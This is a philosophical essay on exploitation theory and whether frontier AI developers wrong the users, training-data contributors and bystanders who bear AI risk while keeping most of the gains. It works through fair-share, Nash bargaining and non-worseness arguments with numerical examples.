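# Exploitation theory and whether fairly shared AI gains can still wrong the people exposed to the risk

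## What exploitation means and how the question arises for AI

Exploitation, in moral and political philosophy, means taking unfair advantage of someone for one's own benefit. The idea has roots in ancient and medieval arguments about just prices, and Karl Marx gave it its most influential form in his account of wage labour. Philosophers today apply it to sweatshops, commercial surrogacy, organ sales and drug trials in poor countries. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, presents a similar case. The few companies that build and release these systems expose very large numbers of people to risk, and they say that those people will gain overall. If they are right, can those people still have a complaint against the companies that put them at risk and kept most of the gain?

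"The exposed" here means everyone who bears risk from frontier AI, whether or not they use it. A "developer" is a company that builds and releases frontier systems, together with its owners.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001, revised 2022), most philosophers who write on exploitation think a person can gain from an arrangement and still have grounds to complain about it. They disagree a good deal about why.

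### Advantage, surplus and baseline

A chess player can exploit a weakness in her opponent's defence without doing anything wrong. In the moral sense, to exploit someone is to benefit from them unfairly. The benefit distinguishes exploitation from other wrongs. Senior doctors who humiliate medical students abuse them, but a hospital that gains from working its interns long hours for low pay may exploit them. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, someone who benefits unfairly from another person has exploited them even if unforeseen costs later leave the exploiter poorer. (It is less clear whether intending to benefit is enough when no benefit follows.) So an AI developer could not rebut a charge of exploitation merely by showing that it lost money.

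To measure what each side gains from a deal, philosophers borrow the idea of a surplus from economics. The surplus is the total net gain the deal creates, which the parties divide between them. Suppose a man would sell his old television for $50 or more, and his neighbour would pay up to $100 for it. If they settle on $75, each is $25 better off, and the surplus is $50. Any price between $50 and $100 would leave both better off, but every extra dollar for the seller would come out of the buyer's share.

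The baseline is the situation we compare a person's position with to decide whether she gained or lost. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* describes a hardware shop that doubles the price of a snow shovel, from $15 to $30, when a blizzard strikes. A customer who values the shovel at more than $30 gains if the baseline is going home without one, but loses $15 if the baseline is buying it at the usual price. What counts as a fair price, or a fair share of a surplus, is a separate dispute, and an even split is only one candidate.

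Gains and losses here mean net gains and losses. A worker who would rather have the time off is not worse off for having a job if the pay outweighs the hours. Likewise, a risk from AI has to be weighed alongside any other drawbacks and the benefits, so its existence does not show that the people exposed to it lose overall.

### When both sides gain

Harmful exploitation, of which slavery is the clearest case, leaves the victim worse off than she was and than she was entitled to be. Philosophers spend less time on it because the harm explains most of the wrong. Mutually beneficial exploitation leaves both parties better off than if they had not dealt with each other, so it is harder to explain why it is wrong.

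In the standard example of exploitation, a hiker lost in the desert meets a man with water to spare, who asks $1,000 for a bottle. She reasonably pays, since her life is worth far more to her than $1,000. Both end up better off, yet the seller clearly seems to have taken unfair advantage of her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses a version of this case in the context of AI and likewise concludes that exploitation means using someone's circumstances to gain an unfair advantage, and that the victim need not end up worse off.

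Her desperation alone does not make the sale exploitative. A surgeon who performs a life-saving operation for a reasonable fee does not exploit the patient, who has no more choice than the hiker had. At least on the most common view, the surgeon differs from the water seller because the surgeon's terms are fair.

The hiker is harmed in one sense, since she is hundreds of dollars worse off than she would have been at a fair price. But unlike the slave, she is not worse off than she would have been with no deal at all, so what is wrong in her case still needs explaining. In *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, Valdman argues that the usual prohibitions on harming people, coercing them or using them as means do not fully explain it.

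The examples so far have been of transactional exploitation, which occurs in a single dealing between identifiable people. Structural exploitation lies in rules or institutions that let one group gain unfairly from another, as Marx thought capitalism did and as some feminists have said of traditional marriage. A system of rules can make people vulnerable without itself profiting from them, so anyone making a structural charge must still identify who gains. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) makes a structural charge about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. The field as a whole contributes the work, while the actors who set the rules are in a position to turn the results into proprietary advantage and influence. Many researchers must comply with those rules, and few can contest them. The paper expressly does not accuse everyone who builds or uses a benchmark of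 blameworthy complicity. This is typical of structural accounts and makes them poorly suited to a complaint against a particular developer.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, whose 1996 book set the terms for much of this literature, distinguishes the moral weight of exploitation, which is how seriously wrong it is, from its moral force, which is what it gives others, including the state, reason to do. Exploitation can be wrong without giving the state good reason to forbid it. The shopkeeper with the $30 shovels may be behaving badly, but if the law cannot make him sell shovels, forbidding the sale may leave the customer without one. Similarly, someone could hold that developers wrong the people exposed to the risk and still oppose a ban.

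### Users, contributors and bystanders

The exposed do not all stand in the same relation to a developer, and the hiker resembles some of them more than others.

Users come closest, because they deal directly with the developer on terms they accept, and often they pay. For a casual user this resembles the sale of the television, though it may be more like the sale of the water for someone whose livelihood has come to depend on one company's system. Businesses can also use AI to exploit people. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* describes an online casino whose AI system picks out vulnerable users to draw them into more gambling. The casino wrongs particular customers through a product, which is different from the wrong, if there is one, of releasing a risky system on terms that favour the developer.

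Developers train models on text, images and code made by people they have often never dealt with, and frequently do so without asking or paying them. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 visual artists and designers, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation for this training. Twenty interviews can show what the grievance is, but give little evidence of how widespread it is. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, points out that Meta trains its models on public Instagram and Facebook posts going back to 2007, and that in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. Artists who need those platforms to reach an audience must accept the training or give up the audience.

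Developers are usually publicly accused of theft, which requires that training violate a property right. Whether it does is contested, partly because a model arguably encodes statistical patterns rather than copies. Exploitation is a different charge and could hold even if the theft charge fails, since one can take unfair advantage of people without taking anything that belongs to them. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) calls the practice exploitation and stresses the risk to creative workers' livelihoods. An illustrator who loses more income to image generators than she gains from AI elsewhere would be a case of harmful exploitation, whatever the average person gains. Similarly, according to *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), the people who bear privacy risks because their data went into training differ systematically from those who get the benefits, such as better healthcare.

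Bystanders neither use AI systems nor contributed to them. If criminals use an AI system to attack a hospital's computers, patients can be harmed even if they have never used AI. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows for exploitation in which the victim is wholly passive, as when someone sells photographs of a woman without her knowledge, so people may be exploited even if nobody has struck a bargain with them. Whether this extends to people on whom a developer merely imposes a risk is one of the harder problems in the subject.

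Bystanders are also the easiest people to leave out when counting costs. *RADE* (2026), a framework for judging whether a deployed language model creates more value than its failures cost, warns that if the company running the system counts only its own losses from refunds, fines and lawsuits, the framework's calculation will omit damage to users and third parties. The system may then look efficient just because its victims have no claim. We can call the omitted amount unpaid risk, meaning the expected cost that a risk imposes on the people exposed to it and that the developer does not pay.

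*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their judgements. For most risks, they assigned primary responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their judgements about who is most vulnerable followed a quite different pattern, which is some evidence that experts see responsibility and vulnerability as falling on different groups. But these judgements are about risk and do not show who gains, which we would need to know to assess a charge of exploitation.

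One person can be both a user and a contributor. An illustrator whose drawings were used to train an image model may also subscribe to it. Like bystanders, she bears the risk that strangers will misuse it.

### A worked example

Suppose a new AI system creates a surplus of 100 compared with a world without it. The people exposed to its risks receive benefits of 30 and bear an expected harm of 10, so they net 20, and the developer nets 80. The developer could instead have released a slower, safer version that gave those people the same benefits with an expected harm of only 2. They would then net 28 and the developer 62, for a total of 90.

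| | Benefits to the exposed | Expected risk cost | Net to the exposed | Net to the developer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast version | 30 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Slower, safer version | 30 | 2 | 28 | 62 | 90 |

The risk is of harm that people survive, so compensating them is at least possible. The real figures are an empirical matter and can't be determined from the example.

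The fast version leaves everyone better off if the baseline is a world without the system. Compared with the safer version, however, it leaves the people exposed to the risk worse off by 8 and the developer better off by 18. A developer defending the fast release will cite the first comparison and its critics will cite the second, and both may have their facts right.

The fast version also has the larger surplus. The developer could release it, pay the exposed people 8 to bring them up to the 28 they would have had, and keep 72, which is still more than 62. In the example it pays them nothing, and the whole 10 is uncompensated risk. Such a payment might well satisfy someone who objects to the shares, but it would do less for someone who objects that the developer alone decided how much danger other people should live with.

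The exposed people's net gain of 20 is an average over possible outcomes. If the figures are per person and the risk is a one-in-ten chance of losing 100, then on average nine out of ten people finish with 30 and one finishes with minus 70. All ten had a favourable prospect beforehand, but "mutually beneficial" is a strange description of the outcome for the person who loses.

Philosophers disagree about a case like this. Wertheimer and others locate the wrong in the division of gains, so on their view the developer exploits the exposed if 80 is more than its fair share. The non-worseness claim challenges this view. It holds that if someone has a right not to transact, a voluntary, mutually beneficial transaction with no bad effects on others cannot be worse than no transaction. In the ethics of medical research abroad, the reasonable availability standard requires that a treatment proved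 in a trial be made available to the community that hosted it. The rival fair benefits standard lets the community take its return in any form, so long as the level is fair given its contribution and risks. John Roemer focuses on the distribution of property behind transactions rather than on any single transaction, and asks whether a group would do better by withdrawing with a different share of society's assets. Wood (1995), in *Exploitation*, holds that to exploit people is to take advantage of their vulnerability, which degrades them even when it is not unjust. Nicholas Vrousalis locates the wrong in domination, roughly one party's power over another who lacks adequate control over how that power is used. On his view, a developer could exploit the exposed by using such power to enrich itself, even if the shares were fair. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) find serious difficulties in the accounts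 based on distribution, vulnerability, respect and domination, and propose that exploitation is a wrongful form of social subordination.

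## The view that an unfair division of gains is what wrongs people

When someone gains from a deal but still has a complaint about it, the most common explanation is that the other side took too large a share. This complaint can hold even if nobody lied, made a threat or broke a promise. Alan Wertheimer defended this view in *Exploitation* (1996), which Gorr (1998) described as the first book-length treatment of the subject from a broadly analytic standpoint.

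On this view, the wrong lies entirely in the terms of the deal. As *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation* (2016) points out, the view gives nobody grounds to object to a person who refuses to make any deal. A developer that built an AI system and kept too much of the gains could wrong the people exposed to its risks even though they gained, but it would have owed them no share if it had never built the system. The view therefore needs a measure of "too much", and much of the dispute is about whether a defensible one exists.

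### The competitive price

For Wertheimer, a deal is fair when its price matches what an informed and unpressured buyer would pay an informed and unpressured seller in a competitive market. *A Relational Account of Exploitation in Clinical Research* (Awan 2019) gives a version of one of his main examples, in which a motorist is stuck in the snow late at night. Her life is not in danger, but she faces hours in a cold car. A passing tow-truck driver offers to pull her out for $2,000, and she knows that no towing company would charge more than $300 even in terrible conditions. She reasonably accepts. By Wertheimer's measure, the driver has overcharged her by at least $1,700.

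Richard, in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, uses a second rescuer to explain why a market that does not exist on that road should settle what the driver may charge. A lone driver can charge 100, the most the motorist would pay. If another driver turns up and the two do not collude, the price drops to 50, the least that either would accept. The motorist needs the tow as badly as before, but neither driver can now charge her for that need. The lone driver gets the extra 50 only because nobody else is on the road, and the rescue would have happened without it, since 50 was already enough to make it worth his while.

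I think that last point is the best one in the theory's favor. It explains with a single test why the water seller exploits the hiker and the surgeon does not exploit the patient. It also explains why someone with no alternative is not necessarily exploited. Most people must buy from supermarkets or go hungry, as Wertheimer notes, but competing supermarkets cannot use this to charge what they like.

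The idea is much older than Wertheimer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Locke thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in Dunkirk, where there was near famine, than in Ostend, provided the buyers could afford it. But he thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000 pounds for an anchor that usually sold for 100. The difference is that the anchor's price reflects one man's emergency rather than a general scarcity. Wertheimer likewise objects to a seller who takes advantage of "special" vulnerabilities in the buyer's situation, and he grants that a price unaffected by them may still not be just, all things considered.

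In *What exploitation is*, Ferguson, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked around 550 professional philosophers and 1,500 members of the public to rate how exploitative short scenarios about buying and selling mugs were, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("maximally"). Unequal gains and monopoly power each raised the ratings, and together they raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects. This fits Wertheimer's view fairly well, because his market standard counts a lopsided gain that comes from a monopoly as unfair. The separate effect of monopoly power fits his view less well, and Ferguson and colleagues take the findings to support theories that combine unfair shares with power. In any case, ratings of mug sales are evidence of how people use the concept of exploitation, and can't establish what makes it wrong.

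### Equal shares and basic needs

An even split seems simpler to use as a measure than an imaginary market, and it sometimes gives the right answer. The Encyclopedia describes an employer who gains $10 an hour from a worker's labour. The worker needs $2 an hour to subsist, has no other options, and accepts $3. The employer gets $7 of the $8 surplus and the worker gets $1. Equal division would set the wage at $6, and most people would probably agree that $3 is too low.

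The standard counterexample is a hiker dying of thirst in the desert, who values her life at $1 million. She pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that is worth almost nothing to the seller, so the surplus is about $1 million and she gets 99.9% of it. If exploiting people means taking most of the surplus, she has exploited the seller. An even split would require her to pay roughly $500,000. The measure fails here because the more desperate she is, the more she gains from buying at a given price, and so the more she would owe under an even split.

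In the previous section's AI example, the developer nets 80 and the exposed net 20. Under equal division, each side should have 50, so the developer owes 30. This looks like the case of the underpaid worker. But suppose the system's main benefit were a cure for a fatal disease. The exposed would then value it as the hiker values water, and their share of the surplus would be close to the whole even if the developer charged them everything they owned. Under equal division, the developer would not wrong them by charging that much. The verdict against the 80/20 split therefore depends on the assumption that the benefits are of an ordinary kind.

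Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder propose a different standard, on which a deal is fair when each party gains enough to meet their basic needs. Their reason is that someone whose basic needs are unmet has a claim on our help because of her value as a human being, and an exploiter disrespects her by treating her need as a chance to make money.

This account of fair terms has trouble with both very poor and rich traders. Two very poor people who trade with each other may each be unable to meet the other's needs, but it would be odd to say that they exploit each other. A rich man who buys another rich man's yacht for far too little has made an unfair deal, even though both can still meet their needs. It is also unclear what the standard requires in a single purchase. If I buy an apple from a poor woman's stall, must the price cover her needs for a day or a year? The answer seems to depend on how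 many apples she sells, which depends partly on how hard she works.

The Encyclopedia adds an objection from moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the losses. If others must trade with me on generous terms whenever I am in need, I have less reason to avoid getting into need. This objection is weak when applied to people exposed to AI risk, since most of them did nothing to bring it on themselves. The apple problem is a stronger objection here. A net gain of 20 may be plenty for a person who already lives comfortably and far too little for one without clean water, and the standard doesn't specify how much of the second person's needs a company must meet because its system puts her at some risk. Need may still affect how bad an unfair deal is, since underpaying a poor person is worse than underpaying a rich one.

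### The bargain two rational people would strike

Economists have a more exact tool in the mathematician John Nash's 1950 account of how two rational people would divide a surplus by bargaining. His solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains. Each person's gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what that person would get without a deal.

The Encyclopedia illustrates this with the sale of a telephone. The seller will take no less than $100 and the buyer will pay no more than $200, so they are bargaining over the $100 difference. If each dollar is worth the same to both, the possible prices compare as follows.

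| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| $130 | 30 | 70 | 2,100 |
| $150 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| $170 | 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| $190 | 90 | 10 | 900 |

The product is largest at $150, an even split. Nash showed that his solution is the only one that meets four conditions: it leaves no mutual gain unclaimed, it does not depend on the units in which we measure each person's utility, it treats people in identical positions identically, and it does not change when we remove options it did not choose. Brian Barry defended it by arguing that two people who hired an arbitrator would each reject anyone likely to give them less than they could get by bargaining directly, so an arbitrator acceptable to both would have to come close to Nash's answer.

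The split is even only because of the assumption about dollars. Suppose the seller is short of money, so that her first few dollars matter most, and her utility rises with the square root of what she gains. If she gains *x* dollars, the product is √*x* × (100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is about 33, so the price falls to about $133. This is a plausible prediction, since people in need do tend to settle for less, but it is a rather strange standard of fairness, because the person who needs the money more gets less of it.

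A deeper problem is that the Nash solution takes the disagreement point as given. In the Encyclopedia's continuation of the story, the seller is on holiday and a thief has emptied her hotel room. The telephone is all she has left to sell, she needs cash now, and she can find only one buyer. If the burglary cuts the least she would accept from $100 to $40, the surplus grows to $160 and the Nash price falls from $150 to $120. The buyer, who had nothing to do with the theft, is $30 better off because of it. Measured from her new position, the seller also seems to do better, gaining $80 instead of $50, even though she goes home with $30 less. Fairness must therefore involve more than this measure, which counts the change as an improvement for her.

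Fairness also does not always require the Nash solution. If the two parties wasted the same part of their gains and ended with 40 each, they would have been irrational, but neither would have treated the other unfairly.

In the AI example, suppose that the disagreement point is a world without the system, where both sides get nothing, and that each unit of gain counts equally. If the developer can make payments, the Nash solution is 50 each, so the developer owes the exposed 30. If it can't, and the only choice is between the two versions, the product of the gains is 20 × 80 = 1,600 for the fast version and 28 × 62 = 1,736 for the slower, safer one. The solution is then the safer version, although its total surplus is 10 smaller. Both results depend on the exposed being able to stop the release. If the developer can go ahead without them, the disagreement point is the 80/20 split, and there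 is nothing left to bargain over.

### A price for bearing AI risk

Wertheimer meant his market to remove this sort of dependence on who happens to be desperate. But fairness probably does not require buyers and sellers to be fully informed and free of pressure. People buy and sell information too, and universities charge for it. Someone who has left her lunch at home will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and the seller does her no wrong by accepting. It is different if she is drowning and he wants $100,000 to pull her out, or if she is hungry because somebody stole her lunch. The strength and source of the pressure both seem to matter. We could define the fair price as the one a just market would produce, but then we need a theory of justice before we can price anything. Hillel Steiner and John Roemer more or less begin with such a theory.

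Bearing AI risk also has no actual price, because nobody sells it as a service, and only a few companies would be in a position to buy it. An actual price would not help much anyway. Richard notes that if there is only one rescuer in the snow, his price of 100 is efficient, meaning that no other price would make one party better off without making the other worse off, yet it still looks exploitative. So we have to imagine a competitive market, and the result depends on who we imagine competing.

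Suppose first that developers compete for customers, and that the developer's 80 is what remains after it has covered its costs, including a normal return for its investors. Rivals selling an equally good system would undercut it until most of the 80 had gone to the customers. Developers would need to keep enough to make such systems worth building in the first place, and nobody knows how much that is. Under this competition, the fair share for the people exposed to the risk would be far more than the 50 that equal division gives them.

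Now suppose that many groups compete to bear the risk. The expected harm is 10, so groups that care only about average outcomes would accept any payment above 10. The developer would need to pay barely more than that, and the exposed group's net gain would be close to zero. The exposed actually receive benefits worth 30, so by this standard the developer has been generous.

The same standard can therefore give the people exposed to the risk anywhere from almost none of the gains to almost all of them. I doubt either picture fits frontier AI. The first covers customers but not bystanders, who cannot switch to a competitor because they never bought anything. The second assumes that a developer can choose who bears the risk, as a mining company chooses its miners, but a cyberattack or an engineered disease can spread beyond the people who agreed to the risk.

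The standard does set a minimum. An informed person under no pressure would not take on an expected harm of 10 for a benefit worth less than 10. In the example, the exposed people as a group receive 30, which is above this minimum. A bystander who bears the full risk and gets none of the benefits is below it, whatever the group's average, so for her the dealing is not mutually beneficial. But the minimum may be very low for poor people, who often accept danger for little money. Their poverty is a general condition of the market, like the famine in Dunkirk, and Wertheimer's test screens out only special vulnerabilities. The test would therefore let a developer place a risk where people would accept the least money for it.

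Awan borrows an example from Sample in which a club employs a Black waiter, exposes him to frequent racist remarks, and pays him more than the market rate. By Wertheimer's measure, the club does not exploit him, and if it paid him enough, he would be exploiting the club. Wertheimer can reply that the abuse is wrong for other reasons, and that not every wrong at work is exploitation. Awan finds this unconvincing because calling something exploitation is already a serious moral charge, yet on Wertheimer's account the charge carries little weight unless some other wrong is also present. Whoever is right, the example suggests that a developer could pay a fair price to the people exposed to its risks and still treat them badly.

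### If unfair deals are everywhere

Ferguson (2020) argues in *Are we all exploiters?* that even if we settled on a measure, almost every deal would fail it. He takes the bus to work most mornings, and a return ticket costs, say, $5. The trip's value to him changes with the weather and with whether he has a class to teach, but the fare stays the same. If a fair fare depends on how much each side gains, the actual fare will be fair only by luck, and on most days either he or the bus company gets too little. Most deals also fail the just-market standard if unjust advantages are common in the economy, because few prices are then what they would have been without those advantages.

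So if exploitation is simply unfair dealing, nearly everyone exploits someone nearly every day, and it is hard to see why anyone would single out sweatshops. One could accept this, since Peter Singer's argument that the well-off do far too little for the poor also implies that wrongdoing is almost everywhere, and that doesn't make it a worse argument. Ferguson replies that we know who the rich are in Singer's case, but with the bus fare we can be fairly sure that somebody gained unfairly and have no idea who, so there is nobody to blame.

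A user who relies on a chatbot for work one month and barely opens it the next pays the same subscription price for both, and it is difficult to say in which month, if either, the developer took too much. The unfairness is clearer for an illustrator whose drawings helped train an image model without payment, or a bystander who bears risk and gets nothing. We can tell that they receive too little, though we may not know by how much.

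Ferguson keeps unfairness as a requirement for exploitation and adds a condition about the exploiter's state of mind. On his final account, A exploits B if and only if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that these gains wrong B or is culpably unaware that they do. The last clause covers cases such as slave owners who sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races but ought to have known better. The exploiter need not intend the unfair gain. A company that opens a shop in a poor region for strategic reasons, foreseeing that it will pay its few employees unfairly little, is still to blame. Nor must the exploiter believe that the deal is unfair. A man who thinks that exploitation is all about domination, and who knowingly dominates his victim on terms he wrongly takes to be fair, still seems to exploit her.

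A developer would not meet this condition merely by saying publicly that the gains from AI may end up in few hands. That is a prediction about where money will go, while the condition concerns a belief that the developer's own gains wrong someone. A developer could expect to become extremely rich and think this a fair reward for a great achievement. It could even believe that it wrongs people by endangering them without asking and still not meet the first alternative, because Ferguson ties the belief to the gains.

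The second alternative is harder for a developer to escape. A developer that has predicted concentrated gains, and knows that other people bear part of the risk, has most of the facts it would need to ask whether its share is fair. If it never asks, its ignorance begins to look culpable. Calling profit a side effect of a mission to make AI safe would not help, because the shop owner could say much the same about his strategy. Keeping quiet would not help either, since Ferguson points out that people who avoid learning whether they wrong others will usually count as negligent. The case is harder if a developer has examined the question honestly and reached a mistaken answer. On Ferguson's account, that developer may not be an exploiter.

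People exposed to the risk may not care much whether they count as exploited. Ferguson holds that an unfair gain is a wrong in itself, even when the person who makes it is innocent, and that the state of mind he also requires for exploitation adds a further wrong. That state of mind helps to decide whom to blame, but an unfair gain is enough to support a claim to a larger share.

In a later paper, *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Ferguson (2024) argues that even the first condition does not wrong a person who gave morally valid consent. Ferguson had an old smartwatch that he could have sold online for about $75. He considered selling it to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. He asks why an owner who can sell a thing for its fair price, or give it away, should lack the power to accept a price in between. One might reply that a gift expresses generosity, whereas a person who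 accepts an unfair price would gladly have taken more. Ferguson answers that the buyer often can't tell what the seller's motive is, and that it would be odd if that motive determined whether she wrongs him.

If he is right, a user who understood the terms and freely accepted them has waived any complaint about the developer's share, though consent obtained by fraud or coercion would not count as a waiver. A bystander has not agreed to any terms, so she has given no consent that could override any unfairness in her share.

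## The view that a deal good for both sides cannot be worse than no deal

Ferguson's smartwatch argument relies on consent to show that an unfair price may wrong nobody. A better-known argument compares the deal with no deal. If a seller is free to keep his goods, and the buyer benefits from buying them, it is hard to see how selling at a high price could be worse than not selling. Alan Wertheimer called this the non-worseness claim in *Exploitation* (1996).

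In the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, dealing with someone cannot be worse than not dealing with them when four conditions hold:

- there is a right not to deal with them at all;
- the deal leaves both sides better off;
- both sides consent;
- the deal has no bad effects on anyone else.

Wertheimer's 1996 wording did not explicitly require consent. Some later authors added the conditions about consent and third parties, which make the claim easier to defend but limit it to fewer cases.

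The claim only compares two options. To reach the conclusion that an unfair deal is permissible, a defender needs a longer argument, which Berkey sets out in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation*:

1. The seller may permissibly refuse to deal.
2. Dealing on unfair terms is not morally worse than refusing.
3. An option that is no worse than a permissible option is itself permissible.
4. So the seller may permissibly deal on unfair terms.

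These steps don't limit how unequally the gains can be divided. If the argument works for a deal that nets the developer 80 and leaves the people exposed to the risk with 20, it works equally well for one that nets the developer 99 and leaves them with 1.

Most theorists of exploitation doubt this view, and in 1996 Wertheimer did too. He imagined a man who would do no wrong by declining to marry his girlfriend, but who offers to marry her only on unfair terms about money, children and housework. She prefers this to not marrying him. Wertheimer thought that marrying her on those terms could still be morally worse than not marrying her. He later moved closer to the view. According to a review of his *Rethinking the Ethics of Clinical Research* (2011) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he seriously doubted that any sound argument could show a consensual, mutually beneficial deal to be worse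 than a refusal.

### Ice sellers and sweatshops

Matt Zwolinski has pressed this non-worseness claim hardest, first about sweatshops and then about price gouging. In *The Ethics of Price Gouging*, Zwolinski (2008) defines price gouging as sharply raising the price of necessary goods after an emergency, beyond what higher costs require. He argues that it is usually permissible, that laws against it are unjustified, and that it need not reflect badly on the seller's character. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice*, Zwolinski (2009) uses the non-worseness claim only to defend what price gougers do, and concedes that it does not make them virtuous.

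The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, describes how police near Raleigh, North Carolina, arrested four men after Hurricane Fran in 1996 for selling ice at far more than the usual $1.75 a bag. If the men had stayed home, nobody would have arrested or blamed them, and there would have been less ice. It is also hard to find anyone they made worse off, because buyers preferred the ice to their money and people who refused were in the same position as if the men had never come.

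The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg called a wrong that is bad for no one a "free-floating evil". The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates the idea with two patients who need blood when the only available blood matches just one of them. Giving that patient the blood is good for her and bad for nobody, so calling it wrong would be strange. Defenders of the non-worseness claim see the expensive ice the same way, though critics answer that the sellers could also have charged less.

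Sweatshops raise the same puzzle. In *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, Kates (2022) rejects the claim but illustrates it with two imaginary electronics firms. "Apple" uses sweatshops in China, and "Mapple" uses highly automated factories in California. People condemn Apple and praise Mapple, although Apple does more for poor workers in China. In the blog post *Which is Worse*, Zwolinski extends the comparison to his readers, most of whom do nothing that has a lasting effect on the very poor. He grants for the sake of argument that sweatshop terms are unfair, and asks why we should think worse of the employer than of ourselves.

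It isn't obvious why an employer, who already helps the workers most, should owe them still more because of hiring them, while everyone else owes them nothing. *Is Price-Gouging Good?* (2019) makes this point about merchants in a disaster zone. It would be good of the merchants to sell cheaply to the poor, but many of us are richer than a street merchant and do nothing for the victims.

Condemning such deals can also leave the weaker party with nothing, because people who expect a deal to bring extra duties may avoid it. Wertheimer raised this worry about medical researchers, who might run fewer trials in poor countries if every trial brought obligations that nobody had agreed to. AIER, an American free-market research institute, applies this worry to the *Richmond*, a whaling ship that ran aground with a valuable cargo of oil. The rescuing ships acquired all the oil for much less than it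 was worth, and the owners argued that no court should enforce an agreement made under duress. But captains who expect only a minimal salvage fee have less reason to sail close to dangerous rocks.

Another defence of high prices is that they direct scarce goods to the people who value them most. Kominers and Dworczak (2025) show the limits of this defence in *A Price Theory of Price Gouging*. By their definition, price gouging occurs when a price below the market-clearing level would increase total welfare. This can happen when incomes are unequal and a poor person can't bid enough to reflect her need. Someone who holds the non-worseness claim can accept all of this, because the claim compares an expensive sale with no sale, not with a cheaper one.

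### Two lessons

If exploiting someone is no worse than neglecting them, we can conclude either that exploitation is less bad than we thought or that neglect is worse. The first conclusion would mean blaming the ice sellers no more than we usually blame a man who stayed home with a full freezer, and the second would mean blaming that man more.

A developer defending its share of the gains needs the first reading. If neglect is so bad that it is impermissible, there is no right to refuse the deal, and the non-worseness claim no longer applies. Berkey describes a man who has bought a dose of a drug for $10 and meets a woman who will die without it. He offers it to her for ninety per cent of her earnings for the rest of her life, and she accepts. Both gain and both consent, but he plainly wrongs her. Even a defender of the claim can agree, because the man had a duty to sell her the drug at a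 reasonable price and so had no right to refuse.

This is a problem for a developer that emphasises how much good its system will do. The more lives the system could save, the harder it is to argue that the developer was free to withhold it, and so to use the claim to defend the terms. The comparison has limits, since the man could save the woman for $10, while a frontier system costs an enormous amount to build. A duty to build one is therefore hard to believe in, though a duty not to withhold a finished cure is much easier to accept.

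### Users

The net gain of 20 in the worked example is an average, but the conditions apply to individuals. Suppose the people exposed to the risk are users, contributors (people whose work trained the model) and bystanders in equal numbers, and each person bears an expected harm of 10.

| | Benefits | Expected harm | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| Contributors, after any lost income | 25 | 10 | 15 |
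| Bystanders | 5 | 10 | −5 |
| Average | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The claim applies best to users, because the developer has no general duty to sell them anything, they gain 50, and they accept its terms. Few of them read those terms, but Wertheimer did not think ordinary consent requires much attention. One of his examples is a colleague who daydreams while the chair of a meeting asks for unanimous consent. By that standard a click is probably enough, provided the developer has not deceived anyone.

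Guzmán and Munger (2019), in *A Theory of Just Market Exchange*, weigh non-worseness against a stricter standard they call "euvoluntariness", or true voluntariness. According to AIER, the *Richmond* agreement failed that standard because the owners negotiated under duress and without a competitive market. Using a chatbot to plan holidays would presumably meet the standard, but a freelance translator's use of one company's system might not if all the translator's clients insist on it.

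The translator's case also depends on how she came to have so few options. In *Which is Worse*, Zwolinski restricts his argument to vulnerability that the exploiter did not cause. If a company colludes with a government to drive farmers off their land and then offers them jobs, it has not necessarily made them better off just because the jobs are better than their remaining alternatives. A developer whose earlier products destroyed the translator's other sources of work faces a similar objection. Outcompeting her is not the same as seizing someone's land, but it makes her present lack of work a poor baseline for measuring what the developer has done for her.

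The condition about third parties is harder to meet. A system sold to users also endangers bystanders, who lose 5 in the table, so the release as a whole fails the condition. A defender could make the narrower claim that harm to a bystander gives a user no complaint on her own behalf, which seems right. The non-worseness claim, if true, could then excuse the 80/20 split toward casual users, but it would not excuse the release.

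### People whose work trained the models

The claim fails for most contributors because they did not meaningfully consent. The developer was free not to use an illustrator's drawings, but the illustrator had no comparable chance to refuse. Someone who posted pictures on Facebook in 2007 accepted the platform's terms, but could hardly have had today's image models in mind. Writers and artists who license their work to a developer for a fee are in a position much closer to that of users, and the claim might excuse paying them even a very low fee.

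Using people without their consent does not always wrong them. The earlier Encyclopedia entry mentions a driver who follows another car's taillights through dense fog. He benefits from the driver in front without asking her, but few people would think she had a grievance. The failure of the non-worseness claim therefore shows only that the developer needs another defence, not that it wronged the illustrator. The taillights are also a poor model for the illustrator's case if the system takes work away from her. The average contributor in the table gains 15, but an illustrator who loses most of her commissions may end up well below zero, in which case the developer has not benefited her either.

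Kates argues that sweatshop workers are owed more than the wage they accepted because they helped produce what their employer sells. Contributors could make a similar claim even if they had consented and gained.

### Bystanders

The claim fails for bystanders, whatever a fair share would be, because they have not agreed to the deal and they lose 5 in the table.

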